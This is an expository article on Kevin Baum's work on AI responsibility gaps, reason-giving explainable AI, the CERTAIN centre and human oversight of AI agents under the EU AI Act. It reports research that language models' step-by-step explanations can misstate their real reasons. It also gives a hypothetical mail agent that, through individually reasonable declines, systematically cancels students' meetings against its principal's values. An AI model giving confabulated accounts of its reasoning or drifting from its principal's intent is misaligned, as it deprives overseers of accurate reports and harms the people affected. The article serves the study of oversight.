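# Kevin Baum on responsibility, explainable AI and human oversight, and his role at CERTAIN

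## Kevin Baum, CERTAIN and the problem of responsibility for AI decisions

Kevin Baum is a philosopher and computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Saarbrücken. He works on two connected questions: who is responsible for a decision made with the help of an AI system, and what people need to keep such systems under control. In December 2023 he became head of the Centre for European Research in Trusted AI (CERTAIN), a consortium that works on guarantees and certificates for AI systems, and in mid-2026 he sat on its executive board. He has written nearly all of his work on these questions with co-authors, including philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists.

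### The responsibility gap

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a hiring case. Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important management post. If he turns down April, a Black woman, because of her race and sex, it is fitting to blame him, and he can face legal action. Now suppose Herbert's company lets a fully automated system screen, rank and select the applicants, and the system ranks April last and drops her because of her race and sex. The software need not contain a rule about either. It may have given undue weight to her university, her hobbies or her postcode, which can stand in for race. April suffers the same wrong, but Herbert did not exclude her, and it is hard to name anyone who did. The developers are obvious candidates, though they may have had no way to foresee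 the bias.

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn can no longer predict what the machines will do, so they cannot fairly be held responsible for it. He also thought it unrealistic that society would give such machines up. A responsibility gap is a case in which harm comes about through an AI system and nobody can properly be held responsible.

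Many of the systems used in hiring, medicine and the courts are decision support systems, which make a recommendation and leave the decision to a person like Herbert. Having a person decide does not settle whether that person is responsible. If Herbert cannot tell why April came last, he may follow the recommendation without knowing that he is discriminating against her. One possible remedy is explainable AI, which develops methods for making a system's outputs understandable to people. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Kevin Baum* (Baum and Steffen), Baum distinguished explanation from justification. An explanation describes how and why a system arrived at its output. It does not establish that the output is right, although it often helps people judge whether it is.

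"Responsibility" has several senses, and two matter here. Accountability means being a fitting target of blame or praise. Answerability means owing other people one's justifying reasons, whether or not one is to blame. For example, Herbert might owe April an explanation of why the company rejected her even if he did nothing blameworthy. The 2022 paper is about accountability, but Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) worked with answerability in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

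### Baum's training and posts

Baum's CV (2024) lists a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science (2011 and 2013) and a master's in philosophy (2014), all from Saarland University. He took his doctorate in philosophy at TU Dortmund in 2024. His thesis, *Doing Wrong with Others*, deals with the collective action problem, in which many people together cause a harm although no single contribution seems to make a difference. April's case also involves a wrong without an obvious wrongdoer, but the thesis is about groups of people, not machines.

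From 2015 to 2022 he held two research posts at Saarland University, one in Holger Hermanns's computer science group and one at the chair for practical philosophy. From 2018 both posts were part of Explainable Intelligent Systems, a project funded by the Volkswagen Foundation. Baum told Steffen that its researchers wanted to know whether explanation methods can do what people expect of them, such as making systems fairer and more robust or enabling users to decide responsibly based on a system's output. The 2022 paper addresses the last of these expectations.

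Hermanns also prompted him in 2015 to start "Ethics for Nerds", an ethics course for computer science students. The Stifterverband, a German association that supports higher education, named it "Hochschulperle" (university pearl) of the month in January 2019 and later Hochschulperle of the year. Baum taught the course first with Hermanns and then also with Sarah Sterz, and both later wrote with him about human oversight.

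He moved to DFKI in January 2023 as deputy head of a new department for neuro-mechanistic modelling, which builds existing knowledge of how things work into neural networks. He took over CERTAIN on 1 December 2023, according to DFKI's *Kevin Baum is the new head of the CERTAIN Centre*. He also leads the modelling department's group Responsible AI and Machine Ethics (RAIME). According to DFKI's *Research Group Responsible AI and Machine Ethics (RAIME)*, the group studies trade-offs, such as fairness against accuracy, for which there is no universally accepted standard of correctness. Its members want people and AI systems to base their decisions on explicit reasons that others can question, and their aims include closing responsibility gaps and ensuring effective human oversight.

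Since June 2026 Baum has also been a research associate at the Oxford Internet Institute, where he works with the legal scholar Johann Laux on human oversight. His newest project is on AI agents that are safe by design. DFKI's *Dr. phil. Kevin Baum, M.A. M.Sc* lists it as running from October 2026 to September 2029 with funding from the German research ministry.

Published profiles differ on whether Baum still heads CERTAIN. In-Mind's *Kevin Baum* and his page at Saarland University describe him as its head. Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Kevin Baum*, which dates from June 2026 or later, lists him on the executive board, and CERTAIN itself called him an "Executive Board member" in May 2026. The more recent description is very probably right. The centre's website still named him as head in December 2024, so the change came between then and May 2026. Neither DFKI nor CERTAIN seems to have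 announced a date or reason for it, and the centre's current list of its people names no head.

### The AI Act and its duty of oversight

Baum told Steffen that ethical guidelines and developers' good will would not be enough and that AI needed "hard regulation". He had already contributed to the public debate on governance. In May 2023, he, Bryson, Dignum and colleagues published the opinion article *From fear to action: AI governance and opportunities for all*. They came from universities, research centres, the OECD and IBM. The article appeared in the months after ChatGPT's release, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI law and before Baum took up his post at CERTAIN.

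That law, the EU AI Act, frames much of his later work. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such systems effectively while they are in use. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), this means overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the outputs, stay alert to their own tendency to rely too much on the machine, and intervene, reverse an output or disregard it. Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), read the article as requiring more than a person's presence. On their reading, someone who clicks "approve" on every recommendation without judging any of them is not overseeing the system.

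The duty does not bind anyone yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Work on what Article 14 requires is therefore preparation for now, and no regulator or court has had the chance to test Baum and Laux's reading under the high-risk rules.

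The duty applies only to software that counts as an AI system. The official definition, reproduced in Bundesnetzagentur's *Definitions*, is a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, argue that this criterion is too vague to apply to real examples. They trace it from the European Commission's first draft, which defined AI by listing methods, through the influence of the OECD to the final version. They find no clear line between systems that infer and the rule-based systems that the Act leaves out. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Such software can be technically simple and still seriously affect someone's life. If simple systems fall outside the Act, a company could use machine learning to find a set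 of rules, ship only the rules, and avoid the obligations.

Meinel and his co-authors propose looking less at technical complexity and more at "limited controllability". This fits Matthias's diagnosis, since he also traced the problem to a loss of control. How much it would help with a tool like COMPAS depends on whose control counts. A developer can change a simple scoring formula at will, while a judge who receives only the score can do little except follow or ignore it.

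### What CERTAIN is

DFKI opened CERTAIN on 19 September 2023 with a ceremony at Saarland University. The centre is not a separate legal entity. According to its website, it is a consortium that is "legally part of DFKI" and can run projects with outside partners. Most of the partners CERTAIN showed in December 2024 were on the Saarbrücken campus, such as Saarland University and institutes of the Fraunhofer and Max Planck societies. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the French research institute IRT SystemX were based farther away. A separate EU project on AI certification, which began in January 2025 and has its own consortium, is also called CERTAIN.

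Philipp Slusallek, who directs DFKI's Saarbrücken site, founded CERTAIN. In late 2024 Baum was its head, Christian Müller co-head and Slusallek "founding director". CERTAIN's current site lists an advisory board of three professors, including Slusallek, and an executive board of five, including Baum. DFKI called Slusallek the centre's "scientific director" in its report on a February 2026 event. Scientific leadership has thus stayed close to the founder throughout, which is relevant to how much any later head could change.

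The consortium's stated purpose is to develop techniques that "provide guarantees and certifications for AI systems in specific use-cases". DFKI's *CERTAIN* (2025), written for that year's Hannover Messe industrial fair, divides the guarantees into four kinds:

- Guarantees by design: developers build verifiable safety and fairness into a system from the start. At the fair, the centre planned to show software that screens training data for compliance with such requirements.
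- Guarantees by tools: testers check a finished system systematically, for example to see whether the outputs of a generative model are admissible.
- Guarantees by insight: simulations and visualisations let people see how a system reaches critical decisions.
- Guarantees by interaction: people give feedback that improves the system. The exhibit here was an interface on which a user changes parameters and gets new predictions.

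### Baum's mark on the programme

Comparing the centre's plans before and after Baum took over in December 2023 gives some support to the idea that he changed them. At the opening ten weeks earlier, DFKI's *CERTAIN* (2023) emphasised certificates or seals of quality and "functional guarantees", meaning assurance that a system does exactly what its designers built it to do. Ethics was part of the plan, but guarantees came first. "Only on the basis of guarantees can we meaningfully discuss its ethics," Slusallek said. By June 2025 the emphasis was broader, and CERTAIN described guarantees as part of system design "instead of a purely technical testing mechanism". It called transparency, to be reached through "genuine explainability", a prerequisite for accountability, and wanted users to be able to understand AI systems and step in to correct them.

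Baum and the AI Act both emphasise explanation for the sake of accountability and people's ability to intervene. The same statement of June 2025 announces a training programme on the Act's requirements, and a centre preparing companies for that law would have had to address transparency and human intervention whoever led it. No document credits Baum with the new wording. The four guarantees are, if anything, evidence against his influence. The contacts for the Hannover presentation were Müller and a colleague from Slusallek's department, and "interaction" there means feedback that improves a model, not a person's ability to stop a harmful decision.

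Baum's own statements on the centre's website are better evidence. As head, he wrote that researchers do not yet understand well which desirable properties of AI models are compatible, or how to resolve the trade-offs justifiably, and he made it CERTAIN's mission to help with that. This is almost the same as RAIME's research question. He also defended the word "trust" against critics who think that only reliability matters, arguing that people also trust institutions and organisations, which are "inherently beyond formal provability and verifiability". Slusallek had wanted guarantees first and ethics afterwards. Baum thinks trust can be reasonable even where proof is impossible, and he told Steffen that certificates and the standing of the institutions behind them help shape such trust.

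The two programmes meet in joint research with CERTAIN colleagues, which Baum described on the 2024 version of his homepage, *Kevin Baum*. The research concerns how the properties that make up "trustworthy AI" are operationalised and certified. But certification was the centre's aim before he arrived, and it fits awkwardly with the rest of his thinking. A certificate needs a criterion that a system either meets or fails, while RAIME is meant for cases where people cannot agree on one.

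The centre's current site lists Baum under a question about how ethics and practical reasoning can secure "alignment with human values and effective human oversight", even under moral uncertainty. Oversight is therefore a recognised topic at the centre, but not necessarily one that governs the others, since colleagues are listed under their own questions, such as the interpretability of language models or the formal verification of autonomous systems.

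CERTAIN's second Trusted AI Day, on 5 February 2026, dealt with governance, certification and the practical side of the AI Act. DFKI's *2nd Trusted AI Day sends a strong signal for trustworthy artificial intelligence* quotes Slusallek and reports talks by a testing company, the BSI and the French institute Inria, but does not mention Baum. He appears more in the public programme. On 27 May he discussed AI and journalism at the Saarland press club, and two days later CERTAIN held an evening on AI and authoritarianism with Algoright, a non-profit think tank he co-founded. He had told Steffen that he worried more about misuse by states and the concentration of power in a few corporations than about superintelligence.

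The firmest link between CERTAIN and Baum's work on human oversight is funding. He and Laux acknowledge that his work on *Constitutive vs. Corrective* was supported by ToCERTAIN, the project that the European Union's regional development fund and the state of Saarland finance to build up the centre. Grants from the German Research Foundation and the federal research ministry also supported his share of the paper. Human oversight is not part of ToCERTAIN's stated purpose. DFKI's *ToCertain* describes a project on AI with guaranteed functionality and the certificates that industry wants, and the only publication it lists is a study by other researchers of how language models do arithmetic. CERTAIN's published aims don't use the phrase "responsibility gap" either, though RAIME, in the same institute, includes closing such gaps in its programme.

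## The 2022 argument that responsible decisions need the system's reasons

### The forerunner of 2017

Baum first approached the hiring case from the applicant's side. *Two Challenges for CI Trustworthiness and How to Address Them* (2017; "CI" stands for computational intelligence), which he wrote with Köhl and Schmidt, describes a hypothetical bank whose automated system ranks a young Black woman last. She wants to know whether she can reasonably trust that the decision was fair. A complete record of the neural network's activity would accurately describe what caused the ranking, but it would not help her.

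The authors based their standard of trustworthiness on people. Kant's honest merchant never cheats his customers, but only because he worries about his reputation. They can rely on him, but he is not trustworthy, because he is honest for the wrong reasons. Someone who breaks a promise to help a friend move can keep the friend's trust by truthfully explaining that he had to take his father to hospital. By analogy, a fully trustworthy AI system does its task competently, does it for permissible reasons, and can accurately explain its actions by those reasons. People must also be able to understand the explanation. If the system has discovered a property, "blagh", that makes someone the perfect employee, the explanation "She lacks blagh" may be accurate, but people who don't have the concept can't understand it.

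In their 2022 paper, Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith keep the demand for accurate reasons and apply it to the person who decides. The four are equal first authors. They ask what Herbert must be able to know before anyone can fittingly blame him for wronging April.

### Why April needs someone to blame

Baum and colleagues think someone should be accountable for a decision like April's rejection, partly because of incentives. If people can fittingly blame Herbert for discriminating, he has a motive to examine a recommendation before he follows it. They also appeal to justice, comparing April with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster. If nobody is accountable for April's rejection, she is in the same moral position as Berta. But many people helped build and use the system that harmed April, and it seems she should be able to resent someone and demand an apology.

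Baum and his co-authors accept that it would help April if someone were merely answerable to her, but they think a victim of discrimination should also be able to blame someone. They support this view mainly by appealing to intuition and admit that it is open to debate.

### Why the developers often escape blame

In a fully automated process, nobody makes the individual decision, so people can only be blamed indirectly, for an earlier fault such as buying a system without checking it. Often nobody can find such a fault. When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, those who might be at fault include the company that built the car, the supplier of its laser sensor and the firm that operated it, and someone must still find the responsible person inside the company. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

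Careful developers may also be unable to foresee the harm. They often have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, so they cannot easily test for bias based on them, and good overall statistics can hide unfair treatment of women. In the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, a plain-language version of the argument, Schmidt describes a system that an independent body has certified as free of bias, but that is biased only for rare combinations of characteristics, such as a particular race and gender.

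Even the least biased system anyone could build might treat a few Black queer women from poor backgrounds unfairly. Its developers would have done the best they could, so it would be wrong to blame them.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener, who later wrote with Baum, agrees that AI raises a serious problem about responsibility, but he describes it as an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. The 2022 argument can hold despite some of this disagreement, since it requires only that indirect blame often fails.

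"From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence" concludes that important decisions often need a human in the loop, who sees the system's recommendation and makes the decision. It adds that companies remain indirectly responsible where they could and should have done more, and that the law can make them pay for damage even if nobody is morally to blame. Herbert might also expose a fault of the developers by noticing a pattern of biased recommendations.

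Baum and his co-authors allow exceptions. If driverless cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, and emergencies leave no time to hand over control with an explanation, it may be right to accept a responsibility gap. Film recommendations matter too little to justify the effort of closing one. In some cases, compensation might make up for the lack of anyone to blame. They make no exception for lethal autonomous weapons because they consider the stakes too high.

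Hiring involves neither extreme time pressure nor low stakes, but keeping a person involved can have drawbacks there too. If the system is less biased than Herbert, his involvement may give April someone to blame but cause more wrongful rejections overall. Baum and his co-authors believe that full automation is the better choice in only a limited number of cases. This claim depends on how well systems and people perform, and it becomes harder to defend as the systems improve.

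### What Herbert has to be able to know

The next step relies on the epistemic condition, a standard requirement in the philosophy of responsibility. It holds that an agent is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the descriptions that matter. Suppose a woman turns on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour. Her single action can be described both as "turning on the light" and as "electrocuting the neighbour". She could not have known that the second description applied, so she is not directly responsible for the death.

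Likewise, without an explanation Herbert can know that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. A trustworthy organisation has accredited the system, so he has good grounds to believe that it is unbiased, and his ignorance is not his fault. The accreditation therefore helps to excuse him. This is a problem for CERTAIN, because a certificate without an explanation could widen the gap that Baum and his co-authors want to close.

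If an explanation shows that the system counted April's race against her, Herbert can recognise the discrimination. If it lists her university, hobbies and postcode, he may notice that the university is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black. He can then check how the system rated otherwise similar candidates. He may still be uncertain, but he can know that following the recommendation may well be discriminatory. The authors concede that an explanation does not guarantee that he meets the epistemic condition.

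In a fuller version of the case, Herbert knows that even accredited systems can have hidden biases. A critic could argue that if awareness of a risk can make him responsible, perhaps he is already responsible for taking that risk without an explanation. Baum and his co-authors can reply that a general warning is much weaker than a specific reason to distrust this recommendation. That is plausible, but the two differ only in degree, and the paper does not specify how strong the suspicion must be to make him responsible.

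### A disagreement he cannot resolve

In the fuller version, Herbert has read the ten leading applications himself and placed April among the best three. She has more relevant experience than most and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive. The system leaves her out of its top three and gives no explanation.

The system may have made a mistake or be biased against women of colour. It may also have detected something Herbert missed, that people with April's combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. He cannot tell which is true, so he cannot weigh its reasons against his own. Whether he keeps April or drops her, his choice is arbitrary. Even if he maliciously wanted to hire someone unsuitable, he would not know which choice would achieve that. In the authors' view, he is not directly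 responsible for the result.

In reply to the objection that people and systems usually agree, Baum and his co-authors argue that unexplained advice is either pointless or a threat to responsibility. If Herbert would have made the same choice anyway, the recommendation adds nothing. If it conflicts with his inconclusive judgment, it could improve his decision, but without an explanation it deprives him of the knowledge he needs to be responsible.

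The claim that the system's recommendation is pointless when it agrees with Herbert goes too far, since a second opinion can justify greater confidence in a decision without changing it. An unexplained disagreement can also be useful, because it gives Herbert a reason to reread the file, where he may find that he misread April's work history. The dilemma is more convincing when he has rechecked everything and the disagreement remains.

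He might then trust whichever of them has been right more often. Baum and his co-authors concede that this can work, but the two records may be equally good, and a record is hard to establish in hiring because nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have performed. Schmidt has since examined reliable but opaque systems in medicine. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (2025), which PhilPeople lists among her publications, discusses an AI system that predicts the risk of recurring breast cancer. According to its subtitle, the use of AI undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes contexts. If so, even a good track record may not be enough.

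### Why the explanation should give reasons

Several kinds of explanation could help Herbert, but the authors favour reason explanations. These give the considerations the system relied on, along with the weight and role of each. People already use such explanations to settle disagreements with each other.

The authors distinguish normative from motivating reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. A motivating reason is a consideration on which someone acts, whether or not it is true. Someone who eats spinach because she wrongly believes it is rich in iron has a motivating reason that is not a normative one. Because the system can be wrong, Herbert needs to know its motivating reasons so that he can compare them with the facts.

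For AI systems, the authors use "motivating reason" in a functional sense to mean information that plays a certain part in producing the recommendation. The term does not imply that the system is aware of anything.

With this information Herbert can find the source of the disagreement. It may be a disagreement of fact. For example, he may believe that April has more experience than the other candidates, while the system's data show that she has less, and he can check which is correct. Or it may be a disagreement of relation, in which both use the same facts but give them different weight, or one counts a fact in April's favour and the other counts it against her. A fact can also strengthen, weaken or disable another reason.

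A version of the case based on the 2019 American college admissions scandal illustrates this. Herbert and the system both have the information that Yale admitted April after her mother bribed the school. Both treat the bribe as a disabler, so her Yale education no longer counts in her favour. The system also treats the bribe as evidence that April lacks integrity, which counts against her. Herbert, who has few scruples in this version, sees it instead as a sign of a rich and well-connected family that could benefit the company.

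If he receives only a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the outcome, he learns that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe. This is true, but it doesn't show him, as a reason explanation would, whether the bribe only cancelled the value of her degree, which he accepts, or also counted against her, which he disputes.

A single counterfactual leaves out this difference, but a set of them might recover it. Herbert could ask how the system would rank a similar applicant who had not gone to Yale, with and without a bribe elsewhere in her record. If the bribe still lowered her rank, it would count against her independently of the degree. The authors acknowledge that counterfactuals can help, though they take extra work, so their main argument for reason explanations is that Herbert can use them more easily.

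### Can a simpler model give the real reasons?

Such explanations are hard to get from a neural network. Information is spread over many artificial neurons, and the process may be too complicated for people to follow or may involve no reasoning in the relevant sense. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that gives roughly the same recommendations as the original in cases like April's, and designing it so that people can properly attribute reasons to it.

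The idea comes from LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model around a single input and highlights the features that mattered most. If LIME highlights snow in a picture that an image classifier has labelled "wolf", the user can see that the classifier relied on the background. Turning such highlights into reasons, with their strengths and roles, would take further work.

But the paper also requires an explanation to name information that actually contributed to the recommendation, which rules out confabulations (plausible reasons invented afterwards). Similar recommendations do not show that two systems have similar reasons. In an example from the 2017 paper, a program receives 5, 3, 0 and returns 0, 3, 5. An observer who sees only inputs in descending order cannot tell whether the program sorts numbers or reverses lists.

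The same problem could affect April. One simple model might reproduce the system's recommendations using signs that a candidate will soon leave, and another using postcodes. If those signs and postcodes are correlated among similar applicants, both models fit. If Herbert received the innocent explanation and reasonably believed it, he would again discriminate without being able to know it, and the responsibility gap would return.

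Baum, Köhl and Schmidt had anticipated the difficulty. They proposed a "Confabulator" to generate understandable candidate explanations, an "Extractor" to recover what actually happened inside the system, and a "Matchmaker" to choose the candidate that fits. The chosen explanation must account for the same outputs as the actual one, and it must be permissible exactly when the actual one is. The first requirement is again about behaviour. The second concerns the system's real reasons, but the Matchmaker can check it only if it can already determine whether those reasons were permissible, which is what the rejected applicant wanted to find out. They presented the mechanism as a sketch and expected difficult obstacles.

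An approximating model alone therefore does not meet the paper's ban on confabulation. Baum and his co-authors have a partial defence in their functional view of reasons, on which what matters is how a system is disposed to respond to information. They also point out that explanations of human action simplify far more complex processes. On this view, a simple model could be accurate enough if it matched the original across a wide range of cases, including cases chosen to separate rival explanations. For example, testers could change April's postcode while keeping the signs of early departure the same, and see what the original system recommends. Agreement on a narrow set of similar applicants would not be enough.

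*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) proposes a first step towards a more direct method. It uses a formal theory of reasons to interpret the network itself, which is closer to what the Extractor does.

Language models can state reasons in ordinary words, which seems to offer an easier solution, but those reasons may not be the real ones. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) cites evidence of this. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's step-by-step reasoning could systematically misrepresent the real reason for its answer, and other researchers found that GPT-4 gave coherent explanations even for wrong or nonsensical outputs. Both findings concern models from 2023, so they do not show how often current models misstate their reasons. But they show that a fluent explanation can be a confabulation, so a model's own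 account is not reliable without a separate check.

### Whether AI systems have reasons at all

Another, more basic objection to the proposal is that an AI system has no reasons to report. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff names Baum and his co-authors among those who explicitly defend the view he rejects. Taylor (2023) raises a related doubt in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, where she argues that the moral motives for explainable AI often call for explanations that are difficult or impossible to obtain from automated systems.

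Three of the 2022 authors, including Schmidt and Baum, returned to the question with Maximilian Schlüter in *The Reasons of AI Systems*. They argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well for them, and then answer four objections. The 2022 paper had already argued that a system that works well responds reliably to facts that really favour its recommendations. Such success supports talk of reasons in the functional sense, but it does not establish which reasons lay behind a particular output, which is what Herbert needs to know about April's ranking.

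Marchettoni (2025) sets a different test in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*. He argues that the complexity of neural networks does not prevent AI systems from being rational agents, and that a system qualifies if it can take part in giving and asking for reasons. In *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025), Schmidt herself finds it plausible that current AI systems lack powers of the human kind. She contrasts human powers with the fragility of a glass, which breaks whenever something strikes it. Her view is compatible with the 2022 paper, which places responsibility on Herbert and requires only that the system have reasons in the functional sense.

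### Explanations and the allocation of blame

Even accurate reasons might not have the effects Baum and his co-authors want. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that the legal practice of giving reasons works largely by restraining the human decision-maker. A judge who must justify a ruling thinks more carefully and worries about how others will review it. A machine has no such concerns, so explaining its output to the person affected does not improve the decision in this way.

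This objection applies mainly to automated decisions. Herbert still has to decide, and he can still feel pressure to justify himself. But another part of the objection, that explanations are very good at increasing a decision-maker's authority, does affect his case. A persuasive explanation may lead him to defer to the system when he should question it. Speith, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, accepts the underlying point. He said in an interview (Speith and Steffen 2025) that merely providing explanations can increase trust even when they give no real insight.

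Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that explanations will shift blame to the wrong party. A system that appears to give reasons may look like an agent that deserves blame. An explanation may also suggest that people such as April can control the outcome and are therefore partly responsible for it. Companies could exploit both impressions to hide their own responsibility. They say little about users like Herbert, but note that such users may take on designers' responsibility because they are close to harmful decisions.

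These claims are about whom people will blame, while the 2022 paper is about whom they may fittingly blame. The two questions are connected because Herbert has less incentive to be careful if everyone blames the software. However, Lima and colleagues infer the effect from research on blame in general. The studies they cite show that people blame AI systems for harm whether or not the systems explain themselves, and Lima and colleagues do not measure how much an explanation adds to that blame. They recommend models that people can understand directly over explanations produced after the decision. Where such a model performs well enough, it would also avoid the problem of confabulated reasons.

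Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that a trade-off between explainability and the attribution of legal responsibility is unavoidable. They distinguish setups in which a person can only stop the machine, makes one decision after it has finished, or exchanges work with it any number of times. Repeated interaction lets the person understand and steer the process better, but makes it harder to establish afterwards whose contribution caused a failure.

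Herbert makes a single decision at the end, and Chiodo and colleagues think his role in this arrangement is relatively easy to identify. They object that the person may not understand the output she receives, which is the problem reason explanations are supposed to solve. Herbert could ask for further reasons without creating the trade-off, provided that his questions did not change the recommendation. The trade-off would arise if he could correct the system's facts or weights and have it rank the candidates again several times.

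Their warning about scapegoats is harder to answer. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Baum and colleagues call the car's human operator the most salient candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. Chiodo and colleagues report that she bore all the criminal liability, despite known flaws in Uber's technology. She was looking down, allegedly at her phone, but the car didn't warn her until 0.2 seconds before impact. No explanation could have helped her in that time. The 2022 paper allows for such emergencies, but it concentrates on what a person can know. To blame Herbert fairly, one would also have to show that he had the time and authority to overrule the system.

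## Human oversight of AI agents and the move from blame to answerability

### What an effective overseer needs

Seven researchers from computer science, philosophy, law and psychology, including Baum, have asked what an overseer needs besides knowledge. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

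- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an organisation that ignores her objections.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose this condition because the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
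- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A racist overseeing university admissions could use the position to override high rankings of applicants of colour.

On their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, which gives the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". The racist overseer is morally responsible for what he does but is not effective, because he lacks fitting intentions.

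Epistemic access corresponds to the epistemic condition of 2022. But Sterz and colleagues now list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, and making the system understandable is only one of them. Several others apply to Herbert. He wants the best candidates for his team, but his role as overseer may require him to invite people who look weaker on paper. Seeing the system's ranking can also bias his reading of the files, so he might do better to judge them first. Having to justify his decisions could make him more attentive. But if he has to file a report whenever he overrides the system, he may let a doubtful ranking stand because he cannot explain his doubt. This complicates the earlier hope that the prospect of blame would make him careful.

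Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in Article 14 of the AI Act, though it barely covers intentions and does not mention understanding a system's input. They consider the article's list of measures a loose collection and hope their four conditions will help courts and standards bodies apply it. They deliberately leave their own definition vague about how much knowledge or power is enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Baum also co-wrote, assesses effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This lets researchers measure a result instead of only checking for the conditions in the 2024 definition.

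### Gates, switches and overseers

Herbert is a human in the loop, but Baum and Laux argue that this alone does not make him an overseer of the system. They classify people's involvement by its causal role. A human in the loop must contribute before any decision comes out. A human on the loop can stop the process or change its output, but it runs without her. A human overseer is a human on the loop who is also systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and who is in a position to reduce its risks substantially.

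People on the loop can act at three times. Synchronous involvement happens while the system is running. Asynchronous involvement comes later, for example when someone reviews and reverses outputs. Anticipatory involvement comes beforehand, when someone sets the limits and norms the system will operate under.

Someone who must click "approve" before each rejection letter goes out can do so without reading anything, knowing what errors to look for or having the time to investigate them. Even if she is conscientious, that role makes her a step in the process. She oversees the process only if she also has the preparation and the capacity to correct it.

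The difference affects how Baum and Laux read two European laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". They argue that, as worded, this restriction depends on whether a person took part in the decision, so someone who approves the system's output without reviewing it could be enough to satisfy it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. A well-prepared person who can intervene from outside may therefore protect applicants better than one who must approve every case.

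The same person can have both roles. A driver chooses the destination, which the car needs before it can set off, and can also take over if its autonomous functions fail. But someone who helps to run a process may lack the distance to criticise it. Baum and Laux recommend that organisations have someone else review the overall pattern of decisions, or design the system to show where the operator's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

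Distance can also disappear gradually. In one of their examples, a clinician oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, her own sense of which patients are in danger has come to reflect how the system assesses risk. She can still override it, but she may miss the same dangers it does.

### Why agents are harder to oversee

An AI agent pursues a goal by planning steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) treats failure as an ordinary part of such systems, because something can go wrong each time a goal is turned into a plan or a plan into an action. In September 2026 Baum, Kiener, Laux and the psychologist Markus Langer addressed the problem in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

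Their main example is the head of a research group who lets an agent manage her professional mail. It sorts messages, drafts replies and arranges or declines meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour. Each time it declines a meeting it has a good reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, and their requests compete with older commitments to journalists and collaborators. By the end of the week, most of the meetings the agent has declined are with students. Their supervisor cares a great deal about mentoring and would never have approved this pattern.

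If she checked every action, she would be doing the work she had delegated, and she could still miss the pattern. If she looked only at weekly totals, she would find out after the students had lost their meetings. The agent also could not learn from the totals which of her commitments it should have respected.

Baum and colleagues therefore want her to do more before the agent starts and after it finishes. They borrow from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated systems into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring becomes harder as automation increases, so more of the work has to go into planning, teaching and learning.

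They also distinguish proximal reasons, which bear on the action at hand, from distal reasons, such as long-term plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car may respond correctly to every reason to brake or merge and still fail to act on its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Human secretaries learn distal reasons through training and conversation. An agent may be able to hold the same conversation, but it will not necessarily behave differently afterwards. Its principal, the person who delegates the work, has to make these reasons explicit.

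### The normative agenda

She does so in a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. The examples here apply them to the mail agent:

- Purposes: what the agent should pursue, and what comes first when purposes conflict. Keeping the calendar clear might rank below keeping students supervised.
- Authorisation boundaries: what it may and may not do. It might have permission to decline meetings but not to send out unpublished manuscripts.
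- Considerations: the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, such as her duty to mentor.
- Escalation triggers: when it must hand a matter back to her. A third refusal to the same student could be one.

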